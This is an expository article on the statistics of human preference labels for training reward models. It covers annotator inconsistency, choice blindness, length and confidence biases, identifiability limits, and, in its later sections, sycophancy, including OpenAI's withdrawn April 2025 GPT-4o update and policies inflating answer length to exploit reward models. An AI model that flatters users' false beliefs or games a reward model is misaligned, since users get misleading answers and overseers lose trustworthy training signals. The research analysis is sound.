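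Suppose A and B have the same mean reward. If the standard deviation of the difference in their rewards is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts only 20% ties, with 23% of annotators significantly preferring A and 23% significantly preferring B. A Bradley–Terry model would give A and B equal scores in both cases.

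The researchers tested how well each model distinguished divisive pairs from agreed ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority choices scored 0.46 and the distributional model 0.62, and both predicted individual annotators' choices with about 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, the best distributional model scored 0.65. The distributional models are a real improvement, but they would still misrank about four in ten comparisons between a divisive pair and an agreed one.

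### Choices that people fail to recognise

Differences of taste are harder to measure if each person's preferences are unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questioned whether preferences are stable with an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. In the original choice blindness experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps.

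Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, participants saw a page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain their choice. Four times per participant, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, with no A or B label and the other response no longer visible. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

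These results do not show that the original choices were random. Participants made each choice with both responses in view, before the swap. To catch the swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked and contradict the website. Some pairs may also have been easy to confuse, because Wu only required the two texts to differ by a little over a tenth of their characters.

The explanations suggest that many participants had chosen for a reason. AI raters, whose classifications Wu checked by hand, compared each explanation with both responses. They traced 69 of the 200 to the response the participant had really chosen and 42 to the substitute, while 71 were too vague to trace. Of the traceable explanations for undetected swaps, 62% matched the original choice. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards,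 so some people noticed it without objecting.

The 42 explanations that matched the substitute cast doubt on written justifications as a check on labels. One participant praised the accuracy of a response they had rejected, even though it contained a factual error. If an annotation platform recorded choices the wrong way round, annotators' later comments might not reveal the mistake.

Participants in Wu's study agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, a κ of about 0.12 if chance agreement is 50%. With 1,000 choices, this is probably better than guessing, but not by much. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others, while Wu's participants chose the better response.

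### Telling the causes apart

Asking the same person again is the direct way to test whether a choice is stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, with a change to "about the same" counted as disagreement. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs the gap could be due to chance.

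A larger analysis also found a weak link between the strength of preferences and their reliability. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 by trying to predict one annotator's judgment from the others'. When the others agreed, the remaining annotator sided with them 3.65 percentage points more often if their preferences were strong than if they were weak.

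If people agree with themselves only 68% of the time, two people could agree 63% or 73% of the time without having different tastes. These figures come from different tasks, so subtracting one from another would not show how much disagreement is due to taste. Measuring that would require having the same people judge each pair twice and different people judge those same pairs.

Some inconsistencies are slips that annotators would correct if someone pointed them out. Ghafouri and colleagues found one in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100. When a chatbot merely repeated the user's prompt, the same annotator scored the response 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

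More often, the annotator seemed to have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. In 57% of these cases, they judged that the content gave no real basis for a preference. One annotator scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, the annotator could reasonably have focused on different things each time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't measure how often annotators are inconsistent.

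Unclear instructions can make annotators disagree even when each is perfectly consistent. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may still answer the same way every time. Repeating the questions would not expose the problem, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, but better instructions might. During work on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers, researchers and annotators disagreed about what made an answer harmless. They were unsure, for example, whether an incorrect answer could count as harmless, and how a chatbot should discuss gun control. The researchers decided that their criteria had been too simple, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after they changed them.

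Real differences of taste should remain after all of this. Two annotators who understand the task, read both responses carefully and each give the same answer again a week later may still disagree with each other about the necklace. Treating one of them as wrong would discard accurate information about what that person wants.

### What counts as an error

Estimates of label noise depend on the standard used to decide which labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. It flagged 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and 39% of those in HH-RLHF.

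Despite these figures, HH-RLHF's annotators were not necessarily ten times as careless as HelpSteer's. HelpSteer's annotators rated single responses, whereas HH-RLHF's compared pairs. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 examples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of pairs in its training set, so they seem to have treated each response as a separate example. A good response can be correctly labeled "rejected" because the other one was better, but a classifier that sees only the rejected response may flag that label as an error. The method may also flag labels that reflect unusual tastes, and it can miss mistakes that most annotators make.

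Researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, but estimates of the labeling error rate based on that figure differ. The crowdworkers' error rate was 37% if the researchers were always right, or 24.5% if both groups made independent mistakes equally often. Wu infers noise of 10 to 15% from the same agreement rate.

In robotics, preference labels are often checked against the reward function that defines the task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human preferences between recordings of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. In two datasets, 60% and 55% of the preferences contradicted the task's reward. Yang and colleagues describe these labels as exceptionally noisy, but random choices would contradict the reward only about half the time, and reversing every label in the first dataset would make 60% of them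 agree with the reward. Unless the excess over half is due to chance, people were judging something other than what the reward measured.

| Data | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | The label conflicts with a classifier's confident prediction | 3.58% |
| HH-RLHF | The label conflicts with a classifier's confident prediction | 39% |
| HH-RLHF | A researcher prefers the other response | 37% |
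| HH-RLHF | The annotator misses the right answer, and researchers err equally often | 24.5% |
| People's own ChatGPT questions | The same person does not prefer the same response three days later | 32% |
| Simulated robot hand, two datasets | The choice contradicts the task's reward | 55% and 60% |

### A second label or a new pair

Developers can collect each additional label for a pair that already has one or for a new pair. In its summarization project, OpenAI usually chose new pairs to get as many labelled comparisons as possible, even though a majority of three annotators matched the researchers' choices more often than a single annotator did.

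A rough calculation supports this choice. Suppose every pair has one right answer and annotators agree 73% of the time. The first label on a pair then carries 0.36 bits about the right answer, while a second adds only about 0.2 bits because it partly repeats the first. A new pair also exposes the reward model to new prompts and responses. The second label is better value only if preparing a new pair costs more than about three-quarters as much as labelling it, as it might if experts have to write the prompts.

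When labels are noisier, less information is lost by labeling the same pair twice instead of labeling a new one. If annotators agree only 58% of the time, the first label on a pair carries 0.12 bits and the second adds 0.10. The second label is then better value if preparing a new pair costs more than about a fifth as much as a label.

The benefit of a second label also depends on how the developer uses it. A majority vote between two people gains nothing, because every disagreement is a tie. The developer could instead ask a third annotator, train on the split itself, or keep only the pairs on which both agree. In the 73% example, keeping only those pairs would cut the error rate from 16% to 3.5%, but it would discard 27% of the pairs, possibly including many on which people really do want different things. When OpenAI filtered its summary data, the reward model generally became less accurate.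 Even labels that annotators had given with low confidence were better to include than to leave out.

Repeated labels are more valuable in a test set, where the developer needs to know the right answer for each pair. If single labels are wrong 16% of the time, a perfect reward model will appear only 84% accurate. Measured against the majority of three independent labels, it will score about 93%. *ResponseRank* takes this approach with MultiPref, training on one randomly chosen label per pair and testing on the majority choice.

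Repeated labels are also essential for measuring disagreement, since a single label can't show whether annotators disagree about a pair. Repeating only a sample may be enough. OpenAI sent 5% of its queries to five annotators in 2019, and in the summary project it took 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. This shows how often different people disagree, but measuring how much of that disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently requires asking some of them the same question twice.

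## What annotators reward without being asked to

Agreement rates reveal random mistakes but not mistakes that annotators share. Suppose all the annotators in a group judge the same 80% of pairs correctly and can't tell which response is better in the other 20%. If they guess on the hard pairs, 10% of all labels will be wrong, and two annotators will agree 90% of the time. If they all pick the longer response on the hard pairs, and length has nothing to do with quality, 10% of the labels will still be wrong, but the annotators will always agree.

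A reward model also learns different things from the two groups. The first group's guesses cancel out as labels accumulate, but the second group chooses the longer response in 60% of all comparisons. After 100 labels, the standard error on that figure is 5 points, so a developer could barely tell it from chance. After 10,000 labels, it is half a point, and the preference for length is unmistakable. Each label carries about 0.03 bits about which response was longer. This preference is a systematic bias, meaning that the labels favour a feature the developer did not intend to reward, and collecting more labels only measures it more precisely.

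### Measurable and expressed preferences

Most research on these biases has tested features that researchers already suspected, such as length, so it can't reveal features that nobody suspects. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead prompted language models to write principles that explain a dataset's labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a more statistical method and applied it to seven datasets. Their method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

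Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference can only concern a feature on which the two responses differ, because labels carry no information about features the responses share. Expressed preferences are those that show up in annotators' choices.

What a dataset can measure depends heavily on how its developers generated the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all. Community Alignment had one model write four deliberately diverse answers, which differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Developers can check for such differences before paying for any labels.

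The method has three steps. First, an embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's vector from the other's captures how the two differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers. Movva and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Theirs had 32 features per dataset, with an average of four active per pair, because two responses usually differ in only a few ways that a person would name.

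Next, a language model read five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described the difference, for example as "uses emojis". A second language model used only this description to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs had more of the feature. The researchers kept a description only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's actual values.

The last step is a regression that estimates how each feature affects the choice:

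P(A over B) = σ(a + bz + cℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the labels. Because the model includes ℓ, a feature gets no credit just for appearing in longer responses. Movva and colleagues then converted b into a change in win rate, which is the average change in a response's predicted chance of being chosen when it has the feature.

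The researchers predicted the labels from all the features together to see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features explain. The average AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.766, so the features account for roughly two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, where annotators gave reasons for their choices, a language model judged that 60.4% of the written explanations fitted at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones.

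### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Across datasets, people favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most of the other preferences were specific to one dataset.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
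| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
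| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. Its users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, while the annotators of HH-RLHF preferred a model that declined violent or illegal requests. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, which would train a single reward model on contradictory preferences.

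Movva and colleagues showed that changing a small number of labels can have a large effect. They found the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed up to 1,000 of the labels and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The paper's abstract reports this as a 37% gain, meaning percentage points. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The reversed labels record LMArena users' choices less accurately, but they improved safety because they replaced the users' judgment with the developer's.

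The regression shows which features correlate with annotators' choices, but not whether they caused them. It controls for length, but a feature can still be a proxy for something else. Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, although three-quarters of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had little to do with the environment, so the annotators were probably objecting to irrelevant advice rather than to sustainability itself. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

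### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced RLHF's tendency to make answers longer to the reward model and the labels. Researchers had noticed this tendency early on but mostly dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm. One of the paper's three datasets, WebGPT, has about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. After training, the language model's average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230.

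To measure how much of the improvement in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the total gain came from improvement among answers of similar length, and the other 98% came from writing longer answers. Length explained less in the other two datasets, accounting for about 73% of the gain for conversations with automatically generated preferences and 47% for technical answers ranked by upvotes.

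Singhal and colleagues then trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Such judges may themselves favour long answers, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged padding, so the policy had to add length by being more descriptive.

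Both stages of training can magnify a weak preference for longer answers, so a preference of 55.7% can be enough to double their length. A reward model picks up patterns that are easy to learn. The one trained on WebGPT predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, 11.5 points better than guessing, and always picking the longer answer would have achieved about half of that gain. The model had little confidence in its predictions for most pairs. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong.

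The policy then exploits whatever the reward model has learned. Suppose a policy writes long and short answers equally often, and the reward model scores long ones 0.23 higher, the difference that corresponds to a 55.7% preference. Under the training objective described earlier, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(0.23/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds rise tenfold, and the policy gives a long answer 91% of the time.

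More recent work has separated length from the features that usually accompany it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed roughly the same. They made 100 pairs each for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery, and three people judged every pair. Reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their rankings contradicted the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases. On average, people mildly disliked having more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model tended to give it higher scores (+0.36). The section on bad labels returns to reward models that rely on length.

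### Confident tone

An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is long, but checking its facts takes work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined whether a confident tone makes people less likely to notice mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample of answers more carefully themselves to estimate the true error rate.

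| Tone of the answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but that cannot explain why crowdworkers missed so many more of the errors in the confident answers. However, the researchers knew the purpose of the study and acknowledged that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased.

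A confident tone seems to make annotators pay less attention to factual errors (a lower attention multiplier in Xing's model), and it may also appeal to them directly. When separate groups rated answers for assertiveness and overall quality, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This does not establish that confidence caused the higher quality ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating far more than a factual error did.

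The results from Movva and colleagues suggest that whether annotators prefer confident responses depends on the setting. Uncertain or evasive responses lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, and definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, where many conversations covered topics like abortion and religion, responses that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to penalize any expression of uncertainty, even when nobody knows the answer.

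### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants and looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preference labels. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted which response people had chosen 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also favored truthful responses.

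They also tested cases where the truth contradicts the user. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as common nutrition myths, and imagined a user who believed each one. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These tests are demanding, since each agreeable answer was the one a similar reward model rated best out of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so they may have chosen the agreeable answer because it convinced them, not because it flattered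 them.

More optimisation sometimes reduced sycophancy. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model more agreeable. The direction depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the responses that the model gives before this stage. Suppose it agrees with a user's false belief with probability p. For a large penalty λ, the objective given earlier implies

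change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when not) / λ

A model agrees more often if the reward model scores agreeable responses higher on average, even if the best correction scores higher than any of them. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

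It is less clear whether human labels create this gap. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to rate how far each response in three datasets agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

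| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, both responses agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception. When its users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they favoured the validating response by 23.4 points. These users were judging replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only playing the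 part of a user.

Even a weak preference in the labels can have a large effect. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a slightly stronger preference than WebGPT's annotators had for longer answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, so their results don't show whether training would magnify the preference. They also warn that a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general from examples in which the user was right.

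### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

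The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a change to how the model used memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

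Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small share of users. It compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. By these measures, people liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

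The user tests were not an independent check, because they relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a policy trained on their clicks will do well in a test that counts clicks, and a larger test would only make the company more confident in the result. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

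Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with and without a short profile of the user just before a request. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14, by 7 points on average, so not all sycophancy in a finished product comes from the labels.

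### Bias or real preference

A preference for long or well-formatted answers can be reasonable. Long answers often contain more information, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and headings help people find what they need. If users like lists, a model that writes lists is giving them what they want. Tastes also differ. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Removing every style preference from the labels would therefore discard some of the information they were meant to record.

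If people like lists for their own sake, they should still prefer them when the content stays the same, which researchers can test by changing only the format and asking people to choose again. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one response had a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time. In their rewritten pairs, the link with human preference grew stronger for lists and weaker for jargon, and people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did. People seem to like lists themselves, while jargon probably appeared in answers that they liked for other reasons. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, whereas AI judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. However, the flattery in these pairs was sometimes blatant, and subtler agreement might have appealed to people more.

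Such tests cannot show whether annotators would keep a preference if they were better informed. Someone may sincerely prefer a confident answer until they learn that it is wrong. To test this, a developer could have annotators choose between two answers, show them an expert's list of the factual errors in each, and let them choose again. If their preference for confident answers disappears, it was a poor guide to what they wanted, but if it remains among answers they know to be equally accurate, it looks more like taste. Hosking and colleagues came close to this test by comparing crowdworkers with more careful judges, but they did not ask anyone to reconsider.

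Further evidence comes from comparing cases where a feature helps with cases where it doesn't. If annotators value length because it brings detail, they should prefer long answers when the question is complicated and short ones when it is simple. If they prefer agreement as strongly when the user is wrong as when the user is right, that preference has little to do with accuracy. Later outcomes can also provide evidence, such as whether people who liked a long answer read it to the end, or whether those who received encouragement still thought it was good advice a month later.

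All of these tests need information that the original labels don't contain, for reasons the next section explains. Even with the test results, the developer must still decide which preferences to treat as bias. LMArena's users may sincerely want a chatbot that never refuses, and careful tests could confirm that their votes record this accurately. A developer who wants a safe model would still treat those votes as biased.

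## What comparisons cannot reveal in any number

Collecting more labels reduces random error, but it can't settle every question about what people want. If two reward functions would lead annotators to make the same choices equally often on every possible pair of responses, no number of choices can show which function is the true one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its true value.

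Rewards can rarely be identified in full, but this is often harmless. For example, adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities nor which response is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this observation into a general test. They group reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a purpose, such as finding the best policy, if all the functions in the same group give the same answer.

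### Rewards that produce the same choices

Skalse and colleagues studied tasks with many steps, such as a robot crossing a room, where each step earns a reward. Annotators compare whole sequences of steps, called trajectories, or fragments of them. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to the total reward of each sequence.

If annotators compare every possible pair of fragments, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories, their choices don't determine when the reward arrives. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a door. Another reward function could give it 4 points for reaching the middle of the room, deduct 4 if it turns back, and give it 6 at the door. If later rewards aren't discounted, every finished trip earns the same total under both functions, so annotators would make the same choices. Researchers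 call this change potential shaping, and it never alters which policy is best.

Comparisons also provide no information about steps that can't happen in the training environment. This becomes a problem if the developer later uses the reward where those steps can happen, because the learned reward for them then depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a more damaging ambiguity, which arises when annotators compare only fragments of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both fragments' totals equally, so the annotators' choices stay the same. But if the task ends when the robot reaches a goal, the constant can reverse the best behaviour. For example, a robot that loses a point per step should hurry to the goal, but if two points are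 added to every step, it gains a point per step and should never reach the goal. In simple grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that rewards learned in the usual way led to catastrophically bad behaviour unless they corrected for this. Skalse and colleagues' result avoids this ambiguity because their annotators also compare fragments of different lengths, such as one step with no steps at all.

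Knox and colleagues also questioned whether people judge sequences by total reward, proposing instead that people judge how far each sequence departs from the best possible decisions. They proved that unlimited choices made this way would identify the best policies. In a delivery game, their model predicted real annotators' choices better than the total-reward model did. The proof holds only if annotators can recognise good decisions, which is hard to assume for tasks they couldn't do themselves.

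### What annotators' errors reveal

Errors can make comparisons more informative. An annotator who never errs reveals which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, and some decisions depend on the size of the difference.

Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that can play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing has a reward of −10. If winning has a reward of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if winning has a reward of 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. An error-free annotator prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so even unlimited labels can't determine whether the agent should gamble.

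Suppose annotators make errors, and the log-odds of their choices equal a tenth of the reward difference. They will prefer winning to safety 75% of the time if winning is worth 11, and 71% of the time if it is worth 9. A couple of thousand labels would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

This works only if the developer knows how errors depend on the reward difference. If annotators err 16% of the time however large the difference is, the developer cannot infer its size from their errors. Even similar assumptions can give different answers. If annotators favour one response 75% of the time in one comparison and 99% in another, the second reward difference is 4.2 times as large as the first under Bradley–Terry, but 3.4 times if errors follow a normal distribution. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, as well as on unlimited data.

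The strength of a preference also matters when a developer can't improve every answer at once. A change to a chatbot might make its cooking advice slightly better and its medical advice much worse. Even error-free labels would record only that one improved and the other deteriorated. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm limited to such labels can always select the model that people would most prefer. In one of the paper's DPO runs, performance steadily worsened on some of the 100 validation examples tracked. Training was trading off performance on some prompts against performance on others, without any data on which trade-offs people would accept.

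### Reward, attention and defaults

Real choices also depend on what annotators notice and on what attracts them for other reasons. In the attention model described earlier, the log-odds of choosing response B over A are η + βΔ, where Δ is the true reward difference, β the attention multiplier and η the default. Labels can reveal only the sum. Suppose 43% of annotators choose B in the rice example, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.3. All of these explanations fit:

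| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is much better, but few annotators notice and A's tone attracts them | 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| A is slightly better, and annotators take this fully into account | −0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| The responses are equally good, but A's tone attracts annotators | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| A is much better, but few annotators notice | −3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Xing proves that this ambiguity affects whole datasets. A sceptic can pick any reward for each response and any attention multiplier for each pair, then explain the observed log-odds perfectly by setting

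η = observed log-odds − βΔ

Even without defaults (η always zero), any set of rewards fits as long as the response with the higher reward wins the majority on every pair. The comparisons then determine the order of the responses but not the sizes of the differences, because attention can vary from pair to pair.

A larger reward model would fit the same log-odds and leave the same explanations possible. A developer could start with a prior belief about which explanation is likely, but where the explanations fit equally well, no number of labels could correct that belief. Choosing between them requires a different kind of evidence. Rewriting answers so that only the tone changes, as in the experiments on flattery and jargon, can show how much tone affects choices. Response times, covered in a later section, may also help.

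Some distortions cannot be detected from the labels, however many are collected. If annotators pay equal attention to every pair, β only rescales the rewards, which is harmless. But suppose each response also has some superficial appeal b, such as a familiar format, that makes annotators more likely to choose it over any other response. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly with scores of βR + b, where R is the true reward, so checking how well the scores predict choices would not reveal the problem.

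### Right majorities, wrong scores

When attention varies between pairs, there may be no set of scores that fits the log-odds. Bradley–Terry log-odds are differences between scores, so if A is ahead of B by 1 and B is ahead of C by 2, then A must be ahead of C by 3. Xing shows that a set of scores can fit the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

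People can fail this test even if their preferences never form a cycle. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a similar measure based on triangles of responses, points out that even consistently ordered preferences may have no Bradley–Terry representation.

Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but attention varies. Perhaps A is long and technical, so annotators struggle to judge it against anything, while C has an obvious fault that B lacks. For a small positive number ε:

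| Pair | True difference | Attention β | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

Most annotators choose the better response in every pair. Yet the log-odds around the cycle sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero, so no scores fit exactly. Training still produces scores, namely the ones that fit best. When log-odds are small and each pair is equally common, these are approximately the scores that minimise the squared errors. With C's score fixed at 0, and x and y as the scores of A and B, the quantity to minimise is

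(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

2x − y = 2ε

2y − x = 4ε

The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. B therefore scores higher than A, even though A is better and most annotators preferred it. B's large margin over C raises its score, and the direct comparison between A and B is too weak to offset this.

The reversal also happens with larger log-odds. If ε is 0.4, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C:

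| Pair | Annotators who choose the first response | Prediction from fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
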